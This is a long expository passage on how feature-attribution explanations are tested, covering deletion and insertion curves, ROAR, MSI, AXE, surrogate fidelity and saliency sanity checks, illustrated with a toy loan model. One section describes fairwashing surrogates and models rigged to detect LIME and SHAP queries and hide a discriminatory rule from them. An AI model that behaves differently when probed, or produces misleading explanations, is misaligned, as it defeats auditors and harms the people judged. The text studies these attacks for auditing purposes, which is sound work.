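The explanation that names history and delinquency does better on comprehensiveness than the one that names delinquency and inquiries, but worse on sufficiency. Removing history and delinquency lowers the score by 7 points, 4 from the joint effect of a short history and high utilization and 3 from delinquency. Keeping only those two features preserves 3 of the 9.5 points, since a short history adds nothing by itself. Both results are correct, because the refusal depended heavily on the short history, but only in combination with high utilization.

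B would name history and utilization, the last pair in the table. This pair does worse on both measures than delinquency and inquiries, which A would name, because history and utilization share a single effect of 4 points.

DeYoung and colleagues apply the two measures to attributions by selecting the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averaging the results. They also score random rankings, which is useful because a raw figure means little by itself. On film reviews, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.187 against 0.058 for random rankings, and its sufficiency was 0.093 against 0.330, so it clearly beat chance on both.

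The measures can also disagree on real models. On an ERASER dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention weights did slightly better than random on comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081) but worse than random on sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487, where lower is better). On the film reviews, attention agreed more closely than LIME with the words human annotators had marked, but LIME did better on both faithfulness measures. One would expect this if annotators mark the words that ought to matter, whether or not the model used them.

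For images, the usual tests are the deletion and insertion curves from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). In deletion, the tester removes pixels from most to least important and plots the probability of the original class after each step. A good ranking makes the curve drop early, so a smaller area under it is better. In insertion, the tester starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order. A good ranking makes this curve rise early, so a larger area is better.

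The loan model shows that deletion can give the best score to a strange description of a model. Measured in points above the approved applicant, the score falls from 9.5 to 6.5, 4, 0 and 0 in A's order (delinquency, inquiries, history, utilization), and to 5.5, 5.5, 2.5 and 0 in B's order (history, utilization, delinquency, inquiries). With the whole width counted as 1, the areas are 3.8 for A and 4.6 for B, so A does better. But the best possible order is history, delinquency, inquiries, utilization, with an area of 3.2. That order puts history first and utilization last, even though they play exactly the same part in the formula.

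The prediction gaps on important and unimportant features are another pair of measures, calculated by adding random noise to features instead of deleting them. Shanklin and colleagues write that noise in the highest-ranked features should change the prediction a lot, while noise in the rest should leave it about the same. Both gaps measure the size of a change but not its direction, so they also include the effects of features that lowered the score, which comprehensiveness would count against an explanation.

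### Inputs the model has never seen

All these measures run the model on inputs that nobody would submit. Suppose a lender's model also uses age, and the applicant is 22. Replacing a one-year credit history with an approved applicant's twenty-year history creates a person who opened a credit account at age two. The model learned nothing about such people, so its score could be almost anything. If the score changes, the tester can't tell whether it changed because the short history mattered or because the altered application was odd.

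The main objection to perturbation tests is that the altered inputs don't come from the same distribution as the training data, which researchers call the out-of-distribution problem. The miniature loan model avoids this problem only because its formula is known and behaves sensibly for all 16 combinations of factors. An image classifier may not behave sensibly on a photograph with half its pixels painted grey, because nothing in its training set looks like that.

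Petsiuk and colleagues accept that removing parts of an image can add false evidence as well as take away real evidence. If a tester restores an oval patch of a photograph onto a plain background, the classifier may classify the result as a balloon. A heat map could then get a bad score because of the shape of the region it highlights.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how much a classifier's accuracy can fall because altered images are unlike those it was trained on. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, correctly labelled 76.68% of intact test photographs from the ImageNet collection. When a random 90% of the pixels were replaced with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to name the object had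 therefore survived, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

The researchers made the same point less convincingly with artificial data. They tested the worst possible ranking, which put 12 useless features ahead of the 4 that carried information about the answer. As features were removed in that order, accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it didn't fall until all 12 useless features were gone.

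But all 16 features also shared a source of noise, and a linear model can use the 12 "useless" features to cancel the noise in the other four. Similarly, in Haufe and colleagues' example, X₂ had nothing to do with the target but helped remove noise from X₁. So the original model did depend on the 12 features, and the fall in its accuracy was partly a correct result. Retraining showed only that the data still contain the answer without them.

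### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues turned their remedy into a benchmark called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The tester computes a heat map for every training and test picture and replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour. The tester then trains new networks from scratch on the altered pictures and measures their accuracy. Because the new networks are trained on pictures with grey patches, the altered test pictures resemble their training data. If accuracy still falls, the missing pixels probably contained useful information. Better heat maps should cause a sharper fall.

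They tested 18 methods on three image collections, with random rankings and a simple edge detector as controls, neither of which uses the model. Three popular methods (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop) did no better than random, and often worse, at every level of removal, although they had seemed to work when the model was not retrained. Only two kinds of method clearly beat random. Both add noise to the picture many times and combine the resulting heat maps, one by averaging their squares and the other by taking their variance.

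The reverse test keeps only the top-ranked pixels and retrains the model on them, which makes it a version of sufficiency with retraining. It showed little difference between the explanation methods, which makes sense given that a network can learn so much from a random tenth of the pixels.

ROAR's main weakness is that it tests a different model. Hooker and colleagues admit this, and argue that when accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. That argument is reasonable, but it is weaker when accuracy doesn't fall, because the new network may have switched to features that the original ignored. Suppose most applicants with a delinquency also have several recent inquiries. A lender that deletes delinquency and retrains could get a model that predicts almost as well by using inquiries. This would not show that the old model ignored delinquency,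 to which it gave 3 points. *GANMEX* (2020) likewise concludes that ROAR reflects which features are important in the dataset more than it reflects a particular model. ROAR is therefore closer to a test of truth to the data than of explanation accuracy.

ROAR also gives one result for a whole dataset. It can't tell a refused applicant whether the reasons in their own letter are right.

Training networks on altered data also takes a lot of computing. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in all. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of removal with three runs each, or 120 trainings, and had to leave out ImageNet because it would have required too much computing.

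Finally, a method can do well on ROAR for reasons other than accuracy, such as having smoother heat maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran the benchmark on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. With three methods, including Integrated Gradients, the model's accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed. The paper's own method did much better but came slightly behind two other methods with smoother heat maps. When the researchers smoothed their own heat maps, their method did as well as those two.

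Processing a heat map without consulting the model or the data, for example by smoothing it, can't add information about how the model decides. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) base this argument on a theorem of information theory in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. Yet they found that such processing often improved ROAR scores, and they traced this to ROAR's tendency to give blurry heat maps better scores. The effect appeared on three image collections and also in a variant called ROAD.

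The likely reason is that neighbouring pixels resemble each other. If a heat map's top pixels are scattered, the gaps left by removing them are easy to fill in from the surrounding pixels. If the map is blurry, removing its top pixels takes out solid patches, which are harder to fill in. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two successful methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others spread their removals over the picture. Those two methods may therefore owe part of their success to the shape of their heat maps, so a higher ROAR score does not by itself show that one heat map is more accurate than another.

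### Better replacement values

An alternative that takes less computation is to keep the original model and replace the removed parts of the input with less unusual values. Bhatt and colleagues list several possible baselines, including an input for which the model's output is about zero, the average of the training data, and realistic substitutes produced by a generative model. Yeh and colleagues also suggest averaging over several baselines or adding noise to one. For pictures, they recommend removing whole squares, because removing scattered pixels loses very little information.

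Blurring pixels and setting them to a constant value both have drawbacks. Petsiuk and colleagues started insertion from a blurred picture to avoid sharp false edges, and this raised the scores of every method. They did not use blurring for deletion, because a good classifier can guess a small blurred region from its surroundings. They set deleted pixels to a constant value instead, so sharp false edges can still affect the deletion curve.

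Realistic substitutes worsen the dilemma because the more believable a substitute is, the less information the tester removes. In Chen and colleagues' mortality data, for example, heavier people tended to have larger waists. If a tester deletes a patient's waist measurement and a generative model fills it in from body mass index, the patient's record looks realistic, but most of the deleted information is back.

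The choice of replacement value, or baseline, can change the result of a comparison. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which the ranking of six attribution methods on deletion and insertion tests varied with the baseline. A ranking from a single baseline may therefore reflect that baseline rather than the accuracy of the methods.

Transformers, the type of network behind most language models and many image models, allow a more direct option called attention masking, which blocks chosen parts of the input inside the network. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, compares it with three ways of replacing patches of a scan: painting them black, painting them white, or using the lowest brightness in the scan. The black and white values fall outside the range of the test scans. Masking avoids these odd colours because the blocked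 patches take no part in the computation and need no replacement. However, it requires access to the network's internals, and a network trained only on complete scans may still react strangely to an incomplete one.

Practice has changed less than the criticism might suggest. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, from November 2026, still fills the missing parts of an image with the dataset's average colour when measuring deletion, insertion and faithfulness correlation. This makes its scores comparable with older ones but does not address the criticism.

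### Fine-tuning and partial removal

Fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model for a while, is a middle option between leaving the model unchanged and retraining it from scratch. *F-Fidelity* (2024) uses fine-tuning to make the model less sensitive to altered inputs before testing explanations. It consistently outperformed earlier measures in experiments on several kinds of data.

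*Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (Singh, Barsky and colleagues, 2026) describes F-Fidelity and a related measure, R-Fidelity, as removing only some of the relevant or irrelevant pixels at a time. This keeps the altered images closer to normal ones. Combined with fine-tuning, partial removal makes the tests more robust to unusual inputs and avoids most of the retraining that ROAR requires. It also makes the tests less severe, because the model may still reach its answer from the relevant pixels that remain.

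Singh and colleagues object that fine-tuning still alters the model under test, which is a milder form of the objection to ROAR. A fine-tuned network starts from the original's weights, so it probably keeps much of the original's behavior, but it has learned to handle missing pixels, perhaps by relying less on any one region. If a bank fine-tuned its credit model for such a test, it would be checking the explanations in its refusal letters against a model that had not made those decisions.

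*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), which studies the type of language model behind chatbots, argues that perturbation measures can be unfair when different attributions cause different amounts of information loss. An attribution that leads the tester to remove more text may seem to have found more important words. The paper adjusts two existing measures for the expected loss, which makes comparisons between methods fairer, but the model is still tested on text with parts missing.

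### A combined measure from 2026

The measure that Singh and colleagues propose does not alter the model. They call it Minimality-Sufficiency Integration, or MSI, and it combines sufficiency and necessity in one score for a heat map. The tester chooses a threshold and counts the pixels above it as relevant. The score then has three ingredients:

- the model's accuracy on the relevant pixels alone, minus its accuracy on the remaining pixels alone;
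- its average accuracy as the tester reveals the relevant pixels in order of importance, minus its average accuracy as the tester deletes them in that order;
- a penalty equal to the share of the picture that counts as relevant.

The first two make up a base score, and MSI is that score minus the penalty. Before the deletions, the tester also removes all pixels below the threshold. This helps when a picture contains more than one sufficient reason for the answer. In an ordinary deletion test, a second reason elsewhere in the picture can keep the model's confidence high and make a correct heat map look wrong.

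The penalty addresses a different problem, which is that a heat map marking most of a picture can score about the same as one marking much less. Singh and colleagues compared two heat maps for the same picture of a handwritten digit, one marking 25% of the picture and the other 89%. Their deletion and insertion scores were nearly identical, as were their base scores of 0.864 and 0.868. After the penalty, MSI was 0.617 for the map that marked 25% and −0.019 for the one that marked 89%.

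The compact heat map is better for a person reading it, but whether it is more accurate depends on the model. If a network uses most of the picture, a heat map that shows this is correct, yet MSI gives it a lower score. Likewise, all four factors raised the loan applicant's score, so a letter that names all four is no less true than one that names two. The penalty favors brevity, which is more a matter of meaningfulness than of accuracy.

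Singh and colleagues also trained an explanation method, LAX, to do well on an approximation of MSI. On pictures of digits, LAX had an MSI score of 0.582, while the best of five older methods scored 0.128. This shows that a method can learn to score well on MSI, but it is poor evidence that LAX's heat maps are more accurate, because the training target and the test are nearly the same. Results on the older tests were mixed. On CIFAR-10, LAX beat Grad-CAM, a widely used heat-map method, on insertion (0.739 against 0.637) but lost to it on deletion (0.581 against 0.384, where lower is better). Singh and colleagues attribute this difference to pictures with several informative regions.

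The choice of threshold is another weakness. The recommended procedure is to try several values for each model and dataset and keep the one with the highest MSI. Doing this separately for each explanation method scores every method at its best setting, while using a single threshold for all of them may favour whichever method it suits.

MSI saves computation by skipping retraining, but the network then has to classify pictures with most of their pixels missing without having been trained on such pictures. A low score may again reflect the strange picture rather than a bad heat map. AXE, which Rawal and colleagues proposed, checks how well the named features predict the outputs the model has already given, so it never runs the model on an altered input.

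## Accuracy tested by predicting the model's outputs

Another way to judge an explanation is by whether someone could use it to predict the model's outputs. A rule of thumb that correctly predicts every decision of a bank's credit model would pass, regardless of how the model computes those decisions. The tester needs only a record of the model's decisions about real people, and so doesn't have to invent unrealistic applicants, such as one who opened a credit account at age two. The standards body ISO uses the term "behavioural accuracy" for a related idea.

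### Surrogate fidelity

A surrogate model makes predictions of its own, so the tester can simply count how often it agrees with the original. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, credit the measure to a 1996 paper by Craven and Shavlik and write it as

fidelity(c) = (1/|X|) Σ 1[c(x) = b(x)]

where b is the original model, c is the surrogate, X is the set of people tested, and 1[…] is 1 when the two give the same decision and 0 when they don't. Whether the decision was right makes no difference. If the model refuses a good borrower, the surrogate has to refuse them too.

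If the lender in the small loan model refuses anyone who scores at least 5 points above an applicant with no adverse factors, it refuses 6 of the 16 possible combinations of factors. The surrogate "refuse anyone with both a delinquency and several recent inquiries" agrees with the model on 14 of the 16, a fidelity of 87.5% if all combinations are equally common. They disagree only on applicants with a short history, high utilization and exactly one of the other two factors. If such applicants are rare, the surrogate's fidelity will be close to 100%, even though it ignores two of the model's four factors.

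Fidelity is nearly useless for evaluating the explanation of a single decision. It is 1 if the surrogate gives the same answer as the model and 0 if it doesn't, so a surrogate that refuses everyone gets a perfect score on every refusal.

### How AXE works

An attribution makes no predictions, so AXE, the method of Rawal and colleagues, adds a simple algorithm that does the predicting. The idea comes from user studies in which explanations were useful when they helped people predict a model. For each applicant, the tester

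1. takes the n features with the largest attributions, ignoring plus and minus signs;
2. drops every other column from the dataset;
3. finds the k people who are most similar to the applicant on the remaining columns;
4. averages the model's decisions about those k people and uses the result as a prediction for the applicant.

The AXE score is how often the prediction matches the model's output. Each applicant gets their own set of neighbours because each explanation may name different features. A tester who doesn't want to pick one n can compute the score for every n and take the area under the resulting curve.

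Suppose the lender's files contain equal numbers of all 16 combinations, and consider the applicant with all four adverse factors. If the explanation names delinquency and inquiries, the model refused 100% of the people who match the applicant on those two. The figure is 75% if it names history and utilization, or history and delinquency. AXE therefore gives its best score to delinquency and inquiries, the pair from Attribution A. Sufficiency did the same because both measure how much can be inferred about the model's decision from the named features alone.

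Rawal and colleagues also scored the four conflicting explanations of one patient's diabetes prediction. With n = 4 and k = 5, SHAP got 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and plain gradients 0.4, and they conclude that SHAP is the most useful for predicting the model. But each of the five neighbours is worth 0.2, so SHAP's lead over Integrated Gradients is a difference of one other patient. AXE also ignores signs, so it can't settle whether the patient's body mass index counted for or against diabetes, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients disagreed about.

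The published algorithm also doesn't remove the applicant from the data before looking for neighbours. With k = 1, an applicant whose values on the named features are unique would be their own nearest neighbour, so any explanation would get a perfect score.

### Why its developers reject the other tests

Rawal and colleagues base AXE on three principles:

- Local contextualization: a test should not always favour the same explanation for different people.
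- Model relativism: a test should not always favour the same explanation for different models.
- On-manifold evaluation: a score should depend only on how the model treats realistic inputs. (The "manifold" is the region where real data lie.)

They argue that comparing explanations with an ideal one breaks the first two. For linear models, benchmarks often use the model's weights as the correct answer for every explanation. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, any explanation with two positive numbers, the first larger, gets a perfect score on six common measures, because these measures depend only on signs and rankings. The same explanations would also get perfect scores if the weights were 0.99 and 0.01, or 0.99 and 0.98, although these are very different models.

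This criticism of those benchmarks is fair, but it doesn't rule out every answer key. For example, Chen and colleagues give the Shapley value of a feature in a linear model as its weight times the difference between the person's value and the average, which changes with both the person and the model. AXE is also somewhat coarse, since it gives the same score to any two explanations with the same top n features.

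They object to perturbation tests partly for the familiar reason that the inputs are unrealistic, and partly because the tests are circular: a method can score best just by resembling the test. As with infidelity, the choice of changes determines which attribution scores best. Random noise favours LIME, very small noise favours the gradient, and replacing features with their averages, with suitable weights, favours SHAP.

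But someone could design a method to maximise the AXE score, too. It would try every set of n features for each applicant and keep the set whose neighbours best match the decision, without ever querying the model.

EVAL-X, an earlier test of this kind from *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), has a similar problem. It trains a separate model to predict the answer from any part of the input, and is meant partly to catch explanations that merely encode the answer in their choice of features. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) built such explanations for film reviews, using the explained model's predicted labels but no information about how it reached them. With only ten tokens (words or pieces of words) per review, these explanations scored 83.7% on EVAL-X's accuracy measure, high enough to pass the cut-off meant to catch them.

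AXE did well in an artificial example where the right answer was obvious. Rawal and colleagues placed four clusters of points at the corners of a square and used a model that uses only the horizontal position. For a point in one corner, AXE gave a score of about 1 to the explanation with horizontal position as the important feature and about 0.5 to the one with vertical position, for every k up to 10,000. The prediction gap on important features was 0 for both explanations unless the noise was large enough to push the point across the middle, and noise that large often moved it to where there were no data.

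They then compared AXE with eight earlier measures on four real datasets: German Credit, COMPAS (criminal defendants in Florida), Adult Income (US census records) and a set of home-equity loans. They scored six explanation methods and a generator of random attributions on a logistic regression and a neural network. AXE's results were broadly the same with 1, 3, 5 or 9 neighbours. The two prediction-gap measures ranked the random attributions particularly high, although a good measure should rank them low.

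### When two features always agree

Suppose a model uses feature A, and feature B always equals A in the data. An explanation that names B instead of A predicts every output on that data but is false about the model.

In the loan model, let A be the delinquency and B a note that a debt collector was involved. The two always appear together in the lender's files. A refusal letter cites the note, which is not one of the model's inputs.

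None of the prediction tests would distinguish an explanation that names the note from one that names the delinquency. A surrogate that uses the note in place of the delinquency has a fidelity of 1 if it is otherwise exact. AXE finds the same neighbours with either column, so it gives both explanations the same score. EVAL-X should also fail to separate them, because the note carries exactly the same information as the delinquency. A perturbation test would reveal the difference, since deleting the note alone leaves the model's score unchanged while deleting the delinquency alone lowers it by 3. But that test requires an applicant with a delinquency and no note, and the data contain none. On-manifold evaluation excludes the very evidence that separates the true explanation from the false one, so no version of AXE can fix this while keeping that principle.

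If an applicant believes the letter and has the note removed from their file, they become the first person with a delinquency and no note, and their risk score doesn't change.

The two kinds of Shapley value that Chen and colleagues compared give different results here. Suppose a model simply outputs A, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and both features equal 1 for a given person. Interventional Shapley values, which ignore correlations between features, assign 0.5 to A and 0 to B. Conditional Shapley values, which account for them, assign 0.25 to each. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses nearly the same example and calls the conditional values misleading.

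Specialists disagree about which kind to use. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional kind for almost every purpose. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional kind for managing risk, because the interventional kind relies on unrealistic inputs and can give implausibly large attributions to highly correlated features.

Sometimes the reader wants to know about B. Chen and colleagues note that a model can still depend on a sensitive feature through its correlates after someone has deliberately removed it. If a lender drops race but keeps a postcode that tracks it, an attribution that credits race is wrong about the formula. It is still useful to a regulator, but it doesn't belong in a refusal letter, which should explain what the formula used. Chen and colleagues add that a plain analysis of correlations could also find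 this dependence.

The model may also use A only by accident. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) studies models built from many small decision trees, trained repeatedly with different random seeds. When two features are correlated, the one a model happens to use first gets most of the credit. The other gets only a fraction 1 − ρ², where ρ is their correlation, or 19% when ρ = 0.9. If a bank retrains its model, the true reason for the same refusal may therefore switch from A to B. The bank could keep its letters stable by naming both features without ranking them, but readers could then no longer tell which one the current model uses.

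### Surrogates made to mislead

People can also design explanations to mislead. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) demonstrated this with a model for bail decisions that used race and gender. The explanation mentioned neither and used earlier jail terms and missed court dates instead. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model if they saw this explanation than if they saw the model's real rules. The paper also proves that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still mislead in this way. In general, the deception works when a readable surrogate can reconstruct the forbidden features (here, race and gender) from the others.

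Aïvodji and colleagues coined the word "fairwashing" for promoting a false impression that a model is fair. They ran an automated search for surrogates, in the form of short lists of if-then rules, that matched most of a model's decisions but discriminated less. They measured unfairness as the difference in how often two groups receive a given output. On Adult Income, where the model predicts who earns over $50,000, the gap between men and women was 0.13 for the model but 0.058 for the best surrogate, which had a fidelity of 0.908. On data about reoffending, the gap between racial groups was 0.17 for the model but 0.080 for the surrogate, which had a fidelity of 0.748.

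Single decisions were easier to fairwash. The researchers selected 2,634 women whom the model had rejected. Among people similar to each woman, the model treated men and women differently. For every woman, the researchers found a surrogate that also rejected her but showed no gap between the men and women similar to her.

Unlike the case of A and B, this kind of fairwashing can be detected from the model's outputs, because the gap depends only on them. A surrogate with a fidelity of exactly 1 would be just as unfair as the model on the same people, so all the improvement on Adult Income comes from the 9% of cases where the surrogate and the model disagree. An auditor with the model's own decisions can compute the real gap in minutes, but one who receives only the surrogate and its overall fidelity can't.

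A surrogate can predict a model's outputs well and still understate its unfairness. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) looked for surrogates at least 50% less unfair than the model, using four datasets and several kinds of model. Fidelity stayed above 92% on Adult Income, 96% on bank marketing, 90% on credit-card default and 81% on COMPAS. It was similar for people whose data had not been used to build the surrogate. It also carried over to other models. For example, one surrogate had 95% fidelity to the neural network it was fitted to and 93% to 95% fidelity to three other models.

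They suggest working out how fair a surrogate could look at a given level of fidelity. If it could look almost perfectly fair, a surrogate that looks fair is no evidence that the model is fair.

### Models that recognise the explainer

Someone can also rig the model and leave the explanation method unchanged. LIME and SHAP query a model with altered inputs, which software can often tell from real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that apply a discriminatory rule to real people but a harmless one when an input looks like a query. The discriminatory rule used race alone, or gender alone in the lending data.

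With one decoy feature, LIME ranked the decoy first in all test cases on two criminal-justice datasets and in 91% on German Credit. SHAP was somewhat harder to fool. With two decoys, the attack kept race out of first place in 67% of cases on one criminal-justice dataset and 71% on the other. The models built to fool SHAP also copied the original biased model less closely and matched its outputs on only 75% to 91% of unseen cases.

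Rawal and colleagues rebuilt ten such models to see which tests would detect the deception. They wrote the competing explanations by hand, each naming a single feature. A test passed if it scored the explanation naming race or gender above every explanation naming a decoy.

| Test | Failures in 10 models |
|---|---|
| AXE | 0 |
| Prediction gap on important features | 3 |
| Prediction gap on unimportant features | 7 |

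AXE's margins were wide, with scores of 0.955 to 1.000 for the true explanations and 0.680 to 0.765 for the decoys. Some of the prediction gaps' failures were narrow, such as −0.481 against −0.479. The prediction gaps query the model on the same sort of altered inputs as LIME and SHAP, so a model that makes those explainers give misleading results can do the same to the gaps. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, repeats these ten results, so it doesn't add to the evidence.

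The detection rate was 100%, but the decoys were easy to detect. In the original attack on the two criminal-justice datasets, they were artificial features uncorrelated with race. On German Credit the decoy was a real column, but 69% of the applicants were men, so always guessing "man" would have done about as well as the decoy, which scored 0.68 and 0.69. Nobody tried a decoy that closely tracked the protected feature. The better a decoy tracked that feature, the closer its AXE score would be to the true explanation's, and the scores would tie if the two features always matched.

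According to the follow-up, a good test should reveal differences between models that make similar predictions by different mechanisms. AXE can do this only where the predictions differ. If two models agree on every record, AXE gives any explanation the same score for both.

AXE also has no set passing score. A decoy's score of 0.76 looks low only when compared with the 1.00 for race, so evaluators can recognize it as low only if they think to test race and the dataset includes it.

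### Testing the model instead of the explanation

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues doubt that any test can make explanations reliable when the provider wants to mislead. A developer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation, but a bank facing an applicant who might sue wants one that nobody can contest. The bank can usually get one without faking anything, by choosing the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and even the model, if several are equally accurate.

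In their experiments, a typical complex model on German Credit had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest (a large set of decision trees) agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could give different explanations even where the two models agreed. On a breast cancer dataset, SHAP's explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

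They then argue that an examiner must be able to query the model to check that an explanation has anything to do with it. But an examiner who can query the model might as well test it for discrimination directly and ignore the explanations.

This argument is convincing for discrimination, because discrimination is a pattern across many decisions and can be seen in the decisions themselves, as it would have been on Adult Income. The argument is less convincing for a refused applicant, who can't query the model and wants to know which item to fix.

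An explanation can be false even if, as Bordt and colleagues also hold, a complicated model has no unique true reason for a decision. They may be right about that, since attributions A and B were both correct for a very simple model. If a letter gives the debt collector's note as the reason, it implies that removing the note would help. An examiner with access to the model could refute that claim, if it were false, by running the application with and without the note.

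## Testing explanation methods on models altered on purpose

An examiner can check a refusal letter by rerunning the application, but a bank may send thousands of letters. If one program writes them all, a tester can check the program instead. The tester can destroy what the model has learned and see whether the program still gives the same reasons, or build a model that makes decisions for known reasons and see whether the program finds them.

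### Scrambling what the model learned

Suppose a program explains each refusal by naming whichever of the applicant's adverse factors are rarest among borrowers. Its letters may look sensible, but they would stay the same even if the lender replaced the 4, 3 and 2.5 in the small loan model with random numbers, because the program never uses the model's formula.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran this kind of test on heat maps. They took Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, and replaced its weights with random ones in 17 stages, working from the output back to the input. After each stage they compared the new heat map with the original. They also randomized single layers, and repeated the tests on smaller networks trained on images of handwritten digits and clothing.

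In a separate experiment, researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new pictures. If a method produces the same heat map for such a network as for one trained on the true labels, the heat map can't be showing how pictures relate to their labels.

Plain gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, passed both tests, and so did Grad-CAM. Guided Backprop failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. Guided Backprop is a version of the gradient that produces cleaner pictures by discarding negative values on the way back through the network. Its heat maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network was randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

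In the heat maps from Integrated Gradients, a bird was still recognisable after the researchers scrambled many of the model's layers. The rank correlation between maps from before and after scrambling stayed high if they ignored plus and minus signs, but fell to zero almost at once if they kept them. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the picture remains visible in the map even when the gradients are random.

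### Criticisms and revised tests

Some researchers recommended discarding the methods that did badly. That advice looked hasty after later work found that the results also depended on the task, the similarity measure and the order in which parts of the model were scrambled.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. A random network may respond to the digit too, so the heat maps for the trained and random networks can be alike and both correct. They designed tasks without this problem. In one, each picture paired an object from one group, such as an espresso, with an object from another, such as a baboon, and only the first group determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted both objects for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. Guided Backprop and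 plain gradients both passed the test, and Yona and Greenfeld concluded that it may be too weak to distinguish the two methods.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) criticised how the test measured similarity between heat maps. Adebayo and colleagues had used several measures, including SSIM, a common measure of how alike two images are. A method scored better if its heat maps from before and after scrambling had a low SSIM. But two unrelated patterns of noise also have a very low SSIM, so a noisy method scores well whether or not its heat maps mean anything. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, which probably improved the scores of gradient-based methods.

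Binder and colleagues also showed that scrambling from the output end leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the early layers filter out a patch of grass, no later layer can respond to it, even after scrambling. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. When the researchers scrambled one late layer of such a network, its scores for 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original scores. An accurate heat map should therefore hardly change, but the test would give it a low score for this.

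The choice of measure can still reverse a result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes an image classifier with a built-in heat map. Scrambling the classifier's weights produced a new heat map with a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the original, close to the maximum of 1. But the overlap between the two maps' top 10% of patches was only 0.109, about what chance would give. A heat map should change when the weights are scrambled, so this one fails the test under cosine similarity but passes under patch overlap.

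Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs. One averages each heat map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing, so that noise earns less credit. The other scrambles the whole network and drops the comparison altogether. It measures how much more disordered the explanation becomes:

relative rise = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

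Here entropy measures how evenly the attribution values are spread over a set of bins. Under this version, Guided Backprop ranked above plain gradients, the opposite of the 2018 result. Hedström and colleagues also scored the reliability of the tests themselves. A reliable test's results should change under large disturbances but not under small ones. One of the new versions came first in all 16 comparisons, sometimes narrowly. The winning scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.74 out of 1, compared with 0.52 to 0.69 for the original test.

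The entropy version assumes that an accurate explanation of a random model is more disordered, which need not be true. Attribution A of the loan model has the values 2, 2, 3 and 2.5. With random numbers in the formula, history and utilization would still share their joint effect equally, so there would again be one pair of equal values and two others. If the bins are fine enough to separate them, the entropy stays the same and the relative rise is 0, even though A is exact both times. This example shows that an accurate explanation can get a low score, though heat maps with thousands of pixels may behave differently.

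### What a pass is worth

Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether scrambling changes the explanations at all, not to rank methods. By that standard, all the methods that Hedström and colleagues tried, including Guided Backprop, passed.

An accurate method must pass both tests, since a method that ignores the model can be right only by luck. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that passing doesn't guarantee accuracy. Suppose a program computes attribution A correctly and then swaps the entries for delinquency and recent inquiries. Its numbers change completely if the lender scrambles the formula or retrains the model on shuffled labels, so it passes both tests. It is still wrong about every applicant for whom the two entries differ.

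An explanation method can fail this test by giving the same output after the model is scrambled, yet still be accurate. For example, a program that only lists the factors a formula uses would give the same correct list before and after scrambling. The test is fair only if scrambling changes what the explanation is supposed to describe.

Recent papers mostly draw limited conclusions from this test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary diagnostic and cites its shortcomings. *Keeping Parts Honest* (November 2026) reports that scrambling part of a bird classifier reduced its accuracy from 92.0% to 1.5% and the rank correlation of its explanations from 1 to 0. The paper concludes that the explanations depend on what the model has learned, which is the most the test can show.

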